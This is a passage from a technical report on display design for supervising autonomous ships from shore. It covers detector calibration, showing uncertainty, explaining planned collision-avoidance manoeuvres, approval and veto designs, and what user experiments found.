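Developers can correct the scores by fitting a conversion to a separate set of examples. The converted scores better match how often detections are correct, but the conversion normally preserves their order, so the detector gets no better at telling boats from waves. The conversion also doesn't help with a boat that the detector missed, because that boat has no score and doesn't appear in the reliability diagram.

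High confidence scores don't show that a detector is well calibrated. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) calls its detector well calibrated, with typical scores of 0.93 to 0.96 and 99.8% of detections correct. If those figures describe the same kind of detections, the scores slightly understated how often the detector was correct.

### What current detectors miss

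Recent maritime results are much better for large objects than for small ones. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to find vessels and navigational objects in thermal images. The winner reached an average precision of 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. For this score, the box a system draws around an object counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The winner's score was 0.49 when averaged over stricter overlap requirements as well.

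The winning competition entry combined six models and took about 100 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a live display. The organisers' simpler detector processed about 32 images a second but scored 0.63 on the easier measure. A supplier who quotes a competition result should say whether the same model runs on the ship.

Small objects were the main difficulty. Nearly two-thirds of the objects in those images covered less area than a 32-by-32-pixel square. With the camera from the earlier label calculation, a 10-metre fishing boat appears narrower than 32 pixels beyond about 500 metres. In another MaCVi contest, where methods had to divide the whole picture into types of object, the best method scored 95 out of 100 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but only 43 for moving obstacles such as boats and swimmers.

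Performance also depends on whether the detector was trained on similar scenes. Liu and colleagues started with a general-purpose detector that had an average precision of 58% on their ship pictures. Training it on maritime images raised this to 91%, and using sharper pictures raised it to 94%. A detector moved from a sunny test area to a dark winter fjord could also lose accuracy, and a calibration made in daylight would no longer apply. The ranking of detectors can also change with conditions. Two MaCVi entries beat the best overall method at night and in heavy reflections.

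A detector that relies on wakes could raise false alarms in spray and, more worryingly, miss a drifting boat that has no wake. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) proposes a training method that stops the detector from counting a wake alone as a vessel. Unfamiliar objects can also cause errors. An ordinary classifier divides its score among the types it knows, so a floating container may get a high score as a "boat".

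The MaCVi rankings measure accuracy, not calibration, so a buyer has to ask for calibration results separately, split by object size, light and weather. Until a supplier provides them, the screen shouldn't show confidence scores as percentages. When conditions fall outside what the calibration data covers, the label should change to something like "camera: untested conditions".

### Degraded sensors and unobserved water

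The conditions that degrade performance vary by sensor. In their review of sensors, Liu and colleagues list haze, glare and low light for ordinary cameras, heavy rain and hot backgrounds for thermal cameras, waves and rain for radar, and water reflections for lidar. AIS is largely unaffected by weather, but a vessel can send false data.

Operators need to know which water the sensors can observe and what size of object they would detect there. In fog, for instance, the ship might detect a tanker at 8 miles but a small boat without AIS only at half a mile. A green light for working equipment would show little of this, just as it would not show that containers are blocking a camera. The chart could mark the water where such a boat would probably go undetected, including any sector that containers hide from the cameras.

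Hydrographers have worked on a similar problem, marking areas of a chart where the depth data are poor. The present symbols use stars, which clutter the chart and hide good data more than poor data, according to *Subjective & Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*. Colour is also hard to use because, according to *An Alternative Methodology To The Star Symbols* (2020), most primary and secondary colours already have other uses on an ECDIS or don't suit all its day and night modes.

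*Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* (2022), from an ocean-mapping centre at the University of New Hampshire (UNH/CCOM), compared five designs for showing the quality of depth data on electronic charts. The two that did best were see-through textures, in which more lines or dots mean poorer data. In a survey of 94 professionals, most of them mariners, these two received 71% of first-place rankings in day mode. In a laboratory test with 26 students, the dots were quickest to read and produced the fewest errors, while transparent colours were slowest and had very high error rates.

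A remote centre could apply the principle to sensor coverage by leaving well-observed water clear, adding lines where detection is weak, and using a different pattern where there is no coverage. Depth data stay fixed, but sensor coverage moves with the ship and changes with the weather. The texture should change in a few steps, not continuously, or it will shimmer whenever the ship rolls.

The system should also cross-check its sensors. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), Jirak and colleagues surveyed 66 maritime professionals and students, who raised concerns about faulty sensors, jamming and false satellite positions. Comparing AIS positions with radar echoes could reveal that the ship's own reported position is false, much as a radar overlay would have done in the Land's End exercise. A single alert about that is more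 useful to the operator than a display showing twenty tracks as doubtful.

### Do uncertainty marks help, or only slow people down?

Nobody appears to have tested these marks on remote ship operators. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) reports the closest experiment, in which 15 submarine officers used simulated sonar data to decide when they knew another vessel's location well enough to fire a torpedo. One display showed the possible locations graphically, and the other listed them in a table.

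The officers hit the target 80% of the time with the graphics and 62% with the table. Only those who didn't teach this kind of task benefited, reaching 75% with the graphics, close to the experts' 84%. They also made fewer remarks that suggested mental calculation. The graphics contained more information than the table, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The reported 27 hits and 10 misses add up to 37 results, but 15 officers with two runs each should produce 30. Both displays showed uncertainty in some form, so the experiment supports showing it graphically but didn't test whether leaving it out would have been worse.

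Other research on supervisory tasks suggests that the way a display shows uncertainty should match the question the operator needs to answer. Bisantz, Marsiglio and Munch found in *Displaying Uncertainty* (2005) that people can use graphical marks much as they use numbers. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite a study in which an animation helped people judge when a ship would arrive at a pier, while numbers and spatial graphics did not. But DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found that animation usually did worse than static marks in the experiments it reviewed.

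For a remote centre, that points to graphics for position and course, numbers for the range of CPA, and words for existence and identity. Words such as "probable" need a fixed definition, for example that at least 80% of such detections prove correct. Otherwise two operators may read them differently at a handover. (A later section covers confidence attached to a recommended manoeuvre.)

Some evidence supports the objection that all these marks slow decisions. In one experiment in the DST Group review, participants performed worse with a symbol and a written confidence level than with the symbol alone. Block (2013) accepts in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization* that showing operators the causes of uncertainty informs them but uses up their attention. However, the submarine officers took an average of 582 seconds with the graphics and 695 with the table, a difference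 that was not significant. In *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, people choosing helicopter landing sites were no less accurate when the map showed uncertainty.

These findings may not apply to a busy strait, because the submarine task had only one other vessel. Kirschenbaum and colleagues warn that overlapping areas of uncertainty could clutter the screen. But operators would still have to deal with the uncertainty if the display didn't show it. In the simulated encounters of *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, people performed worse when the other ship might turn unpredictably.

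A reasonable compromise is to draw the full fan only for ships where it could change the decision. These are the ship that triggered the alert, any ship the operator selects, and any ship whose range of CPA values extends below the agreed limit. Other ships can keep a small symbol and their source icons.

This rule doesn't work for objects that may not exist, because a faint detection has no reliable course for calculating a CPA. Most displays hide detections below a chosen score, and the sample thermal pictures from MaCVi leave out everything under 0.3. If the fishing boat in the crossing encounter scored 0.2 on the camera, a display with that threshold would hide it from the operator. The software could lower the threshold only in the water the ship plans to turn into, and show what it finds there as hollow symbols beside the camera picture. This would cause more false alarms, but only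 in a small area and when checking them is most useful.

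## Showing the planned manoeuvre and the reasons for it

An intent display shows what the autonomous system is about to do. The simplest one for the crossing encounter is a line on the chart that bends 40° to starboard. An operator who saw only that line would know where the ship was going, but would have to work out which vessel the turn was meant to avoid, how close the two vessels would come and how much time was left to stop the turn.

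A fuller display shows what a supervisor is likely to ask about. The examples below assume that the planner announces the turn three minutes ahead, when the ships are about 4.8 miles apart, and that the company wants them to stay at least 1 mile apart.

| Operator's question | Display element | In the crossing encounter |
|---|---|---|
| What is the ship doing? | Control mode, course and speed | Automatic, on route, 000° at 12 knots |
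| What will it do next, and when? | Planned track with a turning point and countdown | Turn to 040° in 3 minutes |
| Why? | The ship responsible, the CPA without a turn, and the rule | Westbound ship to starboard, 0.36 miles, Rule 15 |
| What has it detected? | A mark on every vessel in the calculation, with a count | One vessel, from radar and AIS |
| What else did it consider? | A rejected option and the reason | 40° to port: crosses ahead of the other ship |
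| When will it ask for help? | The condition that triggers a request | CPA after the turn falls below 1 mile |

Designers can easily overlook the last question. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a stage in which the system tries to resolve a problem by itself for a set time before the operator decides what to do. The screen should show how much time is left. "Still calculating" should look different from "no safe manoeuvre found", because in the second case the operator has to find one.

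### From navigators' tasks to layers of information

Showing all the answers at once could overwhelm the operator. Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, and his colleagues developed a way to divide them into layers. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), the layers are what the system has perceived, its reasoning, its decisions and its planned actions.

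The research started with a task analysis, described in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023). The researchers observed and interviewed navigators on ships' bridges, and also drew on the COLREGs, procedures and case studies. They listed navigators' goals, decisions and tasks, and the information each required, and worked out what would change if software handled collision avoidance and a person supervised it. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the thesis that came out of this work, reports that there were 11 navigators.

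The resulting list covered what a supervisor might need to know, but not how much to show at once. The team sorted the list using a 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For collision avoidance, these stages became the detected objects, the risk picture, the planned actions and their execution.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues argue in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Their display therefore starts with the decision and then adds the information behind it. In a head-on example, the first layer shows the planned track for the next 18 minutes, the label "GW" for "give way", and a panel describing a 12° turn to starboard. The second layer colours the ship on a collision course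 red and another relevant ship orange, and adds a ring showing where own ship can manoeuvre. The third layer marks every detected vessel and shows the state of the sensors.

The work also draws on the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues developed in 2014 for people working with robots and software agents. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels. The first covers the agent's current state, goals and plans, the second its reasoning and constraints, and the third its predictions, including how uncertain they are. The maritime version has no separate layer for uncertainty. Since a 5° error in the other ship's course noticeably changes the closest point of approach (CPA), a designer should add the range of CPA values to the first layer.

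According to the SAT work, constraints are also worth showing for a practical reason, because people can correct them. For example, if the planner rejects slowing down because the ship would arrive late, an operator who knows that the berth won't be free until evening could tell it to ignore the schedule.

Showing the decision first suits an operator who has only a few minutes, but it also makes it easy to stop reading there. If the radar has missed a fishing boat, the only sign on the chart is a missing mark in the third layer. The first layer should therefore state how many vessels the calculation includes, so that an operator who reads "1 vessel" and sees two on the camera knows that something is wrong.

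### Building the display for the crossing encounter

The countdown requires extra calculation because many planners only choose what to do now. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, used a planner that recalculates the ship's change of course and speed every five seconds. To predict when the ship would turn, they simulated all the ships five seconds ahead, reran the planner, and repeated this until the planner first chose to leave the route. The simulated time at that point is the time of the turn, provided the other ship behaves as predicted.

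With that time known, a designer can build the display in six steps:

1. **Track and turning point.** Own ship covers 0.6 miles in three minutes, so the line runs north for 0.6 miles and then bends to 040°. A mark at the bend shows the countdown. The line is dashed before the turn and solid once it begins.
2. **Predicted CPA.** The display gives 0.36 miles without the turn and 1.21 miles with it, plus the range for an uncertain course, 1.06 to 1.35 miles. Matching marks show where both ships will be at their closest, 14.5 minutes after the alert.
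3. **The ship that caused the manoeuvre.** It has the same highlight on the chart, in the camera picture and in the alert.
4. **The rule.** "Crossing, give way (Rule 15)" lets the operator check the planner's classification of the encounter as well as its choice.
5. **A rejected option.** The 40° turn to port is the most useful one to show, because its CPA of 2.06 miles makes it look better. A faint line with the words "crosses ahead" gives the reason against it.
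6. **The time left to object.** There are two deadlines. The ship turns after three minutes, and after about five minutes the same turn no longer leaves 1 mile. An operator who stops the turn at the last second therefore has two minutes to arrange something else.

The prediction also has to cover the return to the route. At the closest approach, the other ship is 0.56 miles west and 1.07 miles north of own ship. If own ship immediately turned back towards its route on a heading of 320°, the relative speeds would be u = −10 + 7.71 = −2.29 and w = −9.19:

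CPA = |(−0.56) × (−9.19) − 1.07 × (−2.29)| / √(2.29² + 9.19²) = 0.80 nautical miles

The ships would come closer again, so the 1.21 miles on the screen would be wrong for the whole manoeuvre. If own ship waits one more minute before turning back, the closest approach is 1.05 miles. A display that ends the track at the first closest approach would not show the ships closing again.

### Approval and veto

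A planner can either wait for the operator's approval or turn unless the operator vetoes the manoeuvre. The difference matters most when nobody responds, perhaps because the operator is busy with another ship or the data link has failed. With a veto system, own ship then makes the turn, but if the planner needs approval, own ship carries on north and passes 0.36 miles ahead of the other vessel.

For this encounter, the veto design is safer, and it is more practical for someone supervising six ships if the notice is long enough. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which giving operators 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 materially affected how takeovers went. But a veto design would carry out the 16° turn to port if nobody noticed it.

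A centre could combine automatic turns with operator approval. The ship would turn by itself if the turn followed the crossing rule and kept the agreed distance, but it would need approval to turn across another ship's bow. If no approval came within a minute, the request would go to a second operator. If the second operator didn't approve it either, the ship would carry out the safest manoeuvre that complied with the rules. This assumes that the flag administration doesn't require the master to approve avoidance turns in advance.

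Requiring someone to approve a plan doesn't guarantee that they will think about it. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) observed that navigators tended to make passive decisions when they used a transparent display. The next section covers such experiments.

Stopping a turn also doesn't solve the problem that prompted it. Own ship would still be on course to pass at 0.36 miles, so the veto button should show that distance and lead directly to the alternatives. Van de Merwe makes the related point that transparency has little effect if the operator has no means of control.

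Jose and colleagues showed four experienced deck officers a design in which the supervisor can approve the planned manoeuvre or take over the ship. In a scenario with two ships approaching head-on, three officers declined the plan because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. A button that postponed the turn while the supervisor used the radio would have suited them better. In the crossing encounter, the button could postpone the turn by up to two minutes, and the screen would have to count down the time.

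### Getting reasons out of a planner

How easily a display can give reasons for a manoeuvre depends on how the planner works. A rule-based planner is the easiest case, because the display only has to report the steps in the planner's calculation. For example, the planner classifies the encounter as a crossing, finds the other ship to starboard and applies Rule 15.

Showing the reason for a manoeuvre is harder with several ships, because the COLREGs assign roles to pairs of vessels. The rules may require own ship to hold its course for one vessel and give way to another. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) presents a planner that extends the rules to any number of vessels and prioritises avoiding collisions over strict compliance with the encounter rules. If a display gave only "Rule 15" as the reason for such a planner's manoeuvre,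 it could be correct but omit the main point, which is the duty the planner set aside.

An optimiser's only reason is that the chosen manoeuvre has the lowest total cost, which means little to an operator. Jose and colleagues therefore compare the chosen manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as the cheapest turn to port. For each comparison, the software finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre improves most and turns it into a short sentence about, for example, the CPA or a COLREGs rule. Here is how that would work with invented costs for the crossing encounter:

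| Cost | 40° to starboard (chosen) | Keep course | 40° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 60 | 2 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Leaving the route | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 80 | 62 |

The planned manoeuvre's biggest advantage over keeping course is 55 points on collision risk, so the display would give the two CPA values. Its biggest advantage over the port turn is 50 points on COLREGs compliance, so the display would cite Rule 15. The operator gets an answer that fits the question without having to read the whole table.

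However, the method only uses costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better, so it would never show that the port turn has the lower collision risk. An operator deciding whether to object should also see the best argument against the plan. The software could find it in the same table by looking for the cost on which the rejected option improves most on the chosen one.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose which alternative manoeuvre was shown, and one thought that slowing down was rarely worth showing because ships seldom do it to avoid a collision. A sensible default is to show the alternative that an operator is most likely to prefer, with the others available on request.

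A learned policy, a neural network that has learned from simulated encounters which action to take, is the hardest to explain because its output contains neither a rule nor a list of costs. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) adds two indicators. One estimates the danger from each ship separately and compares it with the danger of sailing straight on. The other, called attention, shows how much weight the network gives to each ship. In one simulated run, the two indicators followed different trends from 200 to 500 seconds, so an operator could have got a different impression of the network's priorities from each.

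Even when they agree, these indicators only show which ship influenced the network's choice of manoeuvre. A useful safeguard would be a separate program that checks the planned turn against the COLREGs. The screen should then read "complies with Rule 15" rather than "because of Rule 15", since the network may not have used the rule.

### True reasons and plausible ones

An explanation can come from the planner's own calculations, or another program can write it afterwards from the result, in which case it may sound right but be false.

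Suppose the planner misclassifies the crossing as a head-on encounter. Under Rule 14, both ships should then turn to starboard, so it still plans a turn to starboard. A language model that sees only the chart and the planned track might explain the turn as "giving way to a crossing vessel under Rule 15". The operator would find that convincing because it describes the encounter correctly. But the predicted CPA is calculated as if the other ship will also turn, which it won't. The true explanation, "head-on, Rule 14", would have let the operator see the mistake immediately.

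The information the software uses to write an explanation matters more than when it writes it. The system by Jose and colleagues also writes its sentences after the planner has finished, but it bases them on the planner's own costs.

An assessor can use a simulator to test the reason displayed for a manoeuvre. If the display attributes a turn to a westbound ship, the assessor deletes that ship and runs the planner again. If it still plans the same turn, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The assessor can also compare the displayed reasons with the planner's log.

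Linking a language model to the text of the rules makes its advice easier to check, because it can cite a rule, but that rule may still not apply. In an example from *WaterVideoQA* (2026), a boat lies directly ahead. An ordinary model advises slowing down and waiting for it to pass, while the paper's system retrieves Rule 14 and advises a turn to starboard. However, Rule 14 applies to two power-driven vessels, and the system's description mentions only "a boat with a person". If the person were rowing, Rule 14 would not apply, even though the system had cited it accurately.

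### A vision-language model on the bridge

Language models could be most useful when the right action depends on something ordinary planners don't represent, such as the flag signalling divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues tested this with vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input and write text.

After an alert, the system takes one picture from a forward-facing camera, finds the water in it and draws at most 15 numbered straight paths that keep clear of everything that isn't water. The model chooses one path, or zero to hold position. It also writes what is in the picture, why that matters and what to do, in no more than 15 words each. If the answer is late or unusable, the boat holds position. The operator can override the system with a joystick at any time.

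This limits the damage a bad answer can do, because the model can't generate its own path. The model also writes its description before the number, so the description can influence the choice, but the number can still fail to match the description.

The test set contained 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The researchers added the fires and signs to real pictures with an AI image editor. In the first experiment, another language model scored the descriptions from 0 to 1 against answers written by people. The best model averaged 0.87 and took 30 seconds, while a faster one scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Diver flags were much harder, with no model averaging more than 0.62.

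Fluent text is risky because an operator could easily take sensible advice as a sign that the software has understood the scene. The weakest quarter of the descriptions included 64% of all the answers about diver flags but only 1% of those about fires, and in it the models scored 0.16 for recognising the hazard and 0.33 for the recommended action. They sometimes gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without having recognised the flag.

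In the second experiment, at least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model chose an acceptable path in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path furthest to starboard. With 40 scenes, the model's true rate could plausibly be between 52% and 80%, so its advantage is uncertain. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the models find choosing a specific path considerably harder than describing the scene. A good description is therefore weak evidence that the manoeuvre is right.

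In a simulation of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices had a small benefit. After a minute at 1 knot, they had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course had brought it 4.3 metres closer.

Finally, the researchers ran the system five times on a 5-metre research boat near a diver flag, triggering the alert by hand. The system worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to respond. In that time, own ship in the crossing encounter would travel 185 metres and use up a quarter of its two-minute margin. The models date from 2025, and current ones would probably be faster and better at recognition. The tests would need repeating with current models, especially on small and unusual hazards.

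The same five runs were also an early test of the interface. Three of the participants had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. The researchers told them to imagine that they were responsible for ten ferries. All five recognised the hazard to some extent, took control and docked safely. They all thought the system was better than no guidance.

Several participants couldn't tell whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion. The way the boat combined the two sets of commands may have added to the confusion:

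command = (1 − α) × software + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

Here α rises gradually from 0 to 1 after the operator moves the joystick. At first, the software's command keeps its full weight and the operator's has half weight, so the boat follows a mix of both. This makes the transition smooth, but the display has to show clearly that control is shared.

Participants also found the text too long. Those watching the camera view missed the planned path and the time of detection on the map below, and they asked for this information in the camera view. The study had five participants, all from inside the project and most of them beginners, so it can't show how trained operators would perform. But a permanent label showing who is in control is easy to add, and it would help experts too.

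### Long text, impossible paths and changing plans

The model's message in one of the live runs was 48 words long, which takes 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The operator isn't looking at the water during that time. The message for the crossing encounter could be much shorter: "Turn to 040° in 3:00. Give way to ship on starboard bow, Rule 15. Pass astern, 1.2 miles." The operator can open everything else on request. One of the officers who tried the display by Jose and colleagues hardly looked at the explanations in a simple encounter because the track was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could save time with several ships around.

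The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes software that shows an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty or the alternatives, depending on the risk and the operator's workload. This could prevent overload, but the software might estimate the workload wrongly and hide what the operator needs. A short message that always appears in the same place is safer until somebody has tested the adaptive version.

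A ship may also be unable to follow its planned track. The line in the crossing encounter has a sharp corner, but a ship turns gradually. If own ship takes two minutes to turn through 40° at a steady rate, it finishes about 255 metres from where the line puts it. The CPA drops from 1.21 to 1.10 miles, and the turn has to start within about one minute of the planned time instead of two, so the countdown to the second deadline would be about a minute too long. The display should therefore calculate the track and countdown from how the ship turns at its present load.

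The plan may also change during the three-minute countdown. A planner that recalculates every five seconds does so 36 times in that period. If it rates turning and slowing down almost equally, a small fluctuation in the radar data could switch the plan back and forth between them, and an operator might read the reasons for one manoeuvre and approve the other.

It is better to make the planner more stable than to hide its changes of plan, which would make the screen calmer but inaccurate. The planner used by Jose and colleagues does this by penalising departures from its previous course and speed. A designer could also lock the plan for the last minute before the turn, unless it becomes unsafe. If the plan changes, the display should announce the change, cancel any approval already given and show the new reason. It can't restart the three-minute countdown, because the other ship is still approaching.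 If less time remains than operators have needed in trials, the alert should go to a second person immediately.

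## What experiments with displayed plans and reasons found

Van de Merwe and his colleagues tested their layered display on 34 navigators, who worked through 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity and with four amounts of information on the screen. The navigators' situation awareness improved when the display showed more of the system's plan and reasoning. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the added information also affected task performance but not mental workload.

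This result is encouraging for anyone who worries that showing reasons will overload operators. But the thesis summary doesn't give the size of the improvement, how long navigators took to understand each situation, or whether their task performance rose or fell. It also doesn't specify whether they looked at still situations or ran a live watch, or whether the system ever proposed a bad manoeuvre. A display that helps people understand a correct plan may not help them reject a wrong one, so anyone citing the experiment in an approval file should get these details from the full article.

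A later simulator experiment by Madsen and colleagues, including Van de Merwe, had more mixed results. The participants were nautical students and licensed navigators. The display explained the system with labels, diagrams and simulations. The researchers measured situation awareness with a standard method, in which they interrupted the simulation to ask participants questions about perception, understanding and projection.

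Participants preferred the layers that showed what would happen next, but the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended to make passive decisions. It is plausible that the popular layers caused this passivity, since an operator who can watch the software's prediction has less reason to make their own, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### A suggested route without reasons

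Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested a display that was little more than a dotted line on an electronic chart. The participants were seven final-year deck-officer students with at least two years at sea. The researchers told them they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre, and that they knew each ship's position but not the details of its situation.

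When a ship raised a red flag, the student went to a full-mission bridge simulator and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. The ship followed the suggested route unless the student intervened (a veto design). Each student handled eight scenarios taken from real traffic in a Norwegian fjord. An experienced navigator had drawn the suggested routes, but the students thought a working system had produced them. Four of the eight routes were deliberately worse than other available manoeuvres, but none led to a collision.

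Afterwards the students marked their opinions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages. On average they gave the system 60% for accuracy and 58% for trustworthiness, but only 44% for how comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions. Two students said that none of the suggestions had been misleading, although half the routes were poor. (The published answers to this question add up to eight for seven students, so the exact split is unclear.)

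The most useful result came from a scenario where two ships approached from starboard. The suggested route passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other. Students looking at the line thought own ship would turn to port and cross ahead of both, so they had misread the plan itself, not just the reasons for it. Putting matching time marks on all the tracks might have prevented this.

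Five of the seven students found the suggestions much harder to understand when several ships were involved. All seven wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would end. Four asked for the COLREGs rule behind the suggestion, three wanted to know which ships the system had considered, and two wanted several options in order of priority. These requests support many of the display elements proposed in the previous section, but nobody tested whether those elements would have revealed the problems with the four poor routes. Madsen and colleagues also don't report how often the students changed a route, which would be more informative than the students' ratings.

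In *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) studied advice to officers who were steering the ship themselves. The 19 participants, all Swedish men and seven of them students, sailed three scenarios of about 25 minutes each, some with advice and some without. The advice came from Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system from the equipment maker Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed. It can also "play ahead", simulating the manoeuvre on the chart before the officer makes it.

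Participants sailed in the same traffic on separate simulated bridges, so the other ships could manoeuvre at any time, but AIM assumed they would keep their course and speed.

Participants mostly used AIM to check their own plans, and one compared it to a "co-pilot". If its suggestions differed from their plans early in a scenario, they quickly dismissed AIM, and some considered it dangerous. If its early suggestions matched their plans, they were more tolerant of later differences. An operator's opinion of a system may therefore depend on when it gives bad advice as well as how often. Participants thought playing ahead contributed most to safety. Several called AIM a "black box" and wanted to know how it produced its suggestions, though they also worried about information overload.

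These findings come from group interviews, in which participants could influence one another. Aylward and colleagues compared sailing with and without AIM but don't report whether ships passed at safer distances when officers had its advice. The weather was perfect, and no participant had a negative attitude to decision support beforehand.

### Heading bands compared with a route

Remote pilots fly uncrewed aircraft from the ground, so they also depend on a screen. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional pilots videos of two displays. The first used yellow bands to mark the headings to avoid, calculated using an aviation standard called ACAS Xu. The second showed a recommended route, the other aircraft's route and the predicted passing distance.

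A simulated pilot flew the same two encounters with each display. In both, another drone approached from the right on a collision course, and the pilot's drone had to give way, as in the crossing encounter at sea. With the bands, the pilot's drone turned left to the nearest permitted heading, turned back as soon as the bands allowed, and repeated this several times. In one encounter it eventually crossed 1 nautical mile ahead of the other drone, and in the other it never got past and ended up flying parallel. With the recommended route, it turned right and passed 1.3 miles behind the other drone in both encounters.

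The participants' average agreement with the turns fell as low as 42% with the bands but never below 75% with the route. They also rated the route system as more competent, more trustworthy and less risky. Eight of the nine preferred it and one had no preference. With so few people, the share of all remote pilots who would prefer it could plausibly be between 57% and 98%.

Pilots mostly found it clear how each system had arrived at its guidance, but much less clear how the bands would get them safely past the other aircraft. An evaluator who asked only whether the guidance was clear would have missed the bands' main weakness.

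However, the two displays differed in their calculations as well as their drawing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The route system used information about where both aircraft intended to go, while the bands used only their current movements. The simulated pilot also followed the bands more rigidly than a person might. Participants commented 43 times with the bands and 20 times with the route that they would have manoeuvred differently, and some said they would have turned right and passed behind. They never flew the aircraft themselves, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done with either display.

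For a ship's display, the left turn is the most relevant result. The bands showed which headings were unsafe but not which side to pass on, and the nearest safe heading led across the other drone's path. In the crossing encounter, taking the nearest safe heading would mean the 16° turn to port. This supports showing the collision rule on the display as well as the blocked headings. The pilots' criticisms of the route display also apply to ships. Some thought it had too many lines, and others wanted it to show the time to the closest approach.

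### Reasons added to the plan

Jose and colleagues showed each of their four officers four videos of planned manoeuvres, with comparisons to alternatives, and asked them to judge the plans. The officers could pause and rewind the videos. They accepted 12 of the 16 plans. Three of the four refusals came in the scenario where officers wanted to talk to the other ships, so the decisions are weak evidence of whether the displayed reasons helped anyone spot a bad plan.

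The officers rated the comparisons as useful for understanding the system. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload. One officer thought comparisons would help more on large ships, which respond slowly and make an early choice harder to reverse. The simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat. The experiment included no trial without explanations, and Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

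For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues showed still chart images to many more people. Of the 66 who completed the survey, about half were captains or officers of the watch. Participants imagined being a master who arrives late on the bridge when another ship is already close. They described what they would do, then saw the same situation with an assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

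Participants found the assistant easy to understand, but few said they had changed their decision. This does not necessarily mean the explanation was useless. The assistant was always right, and participants' own assessments generally matched the expected answers before they saw its advice, so they had little reason to change them. The scores also left out the predicted closest point of approach and the rule, both of which an officer would need in order to check the decision.

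The survey's eight questions about explanations turned out to measure three different things, so a single score for "explanation quality" would have been misleading. A supplier who quotes such a score should also provide the answers to each question.

Showing the system's confidence may add less than designers expect. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested 56 psychology students on a simplified ship-avoidance task. They found that displaying the system's confidence changed neither how often the students followed its advice nor how far apart the ships passed.

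### Supervising from shore

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes an experiment much closer to the work of a remote centre. The 32 participants, who included navigators and gamers, supervised vessels remotely and each dealt with two critical events. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to notice the problem and take over. Participants had a critical window of either 20 or 60 seconds.

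Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or had no decision support. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

Compared with ratings, this is better evidence that decision support changes what remote operators achieve. But it compares support with no support, so it can't show whether a display should include reasons as well as a recommendation. With only two events per person, it also can't show how operators would behave after months of quiet watches.

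The findings by Aylward and colleagues need more care when applied to remote centres, because their participants had been steering the ship and following the traffic before the advice appeared, so they could compare it with their own plan. An operator who returns to a ship after 50 minutes has no such plan, and the advice may become their first idea of the situation instead of a check on it. A remote centre could ask operators to identify the ship to avoid before showing them the planner's choice, but in the crossing encounter this would use up some of the two minutes left to start the turn. Being able to play a manoeuvre ahead should be at least as useful ashore, because the operator has more to catch up on.

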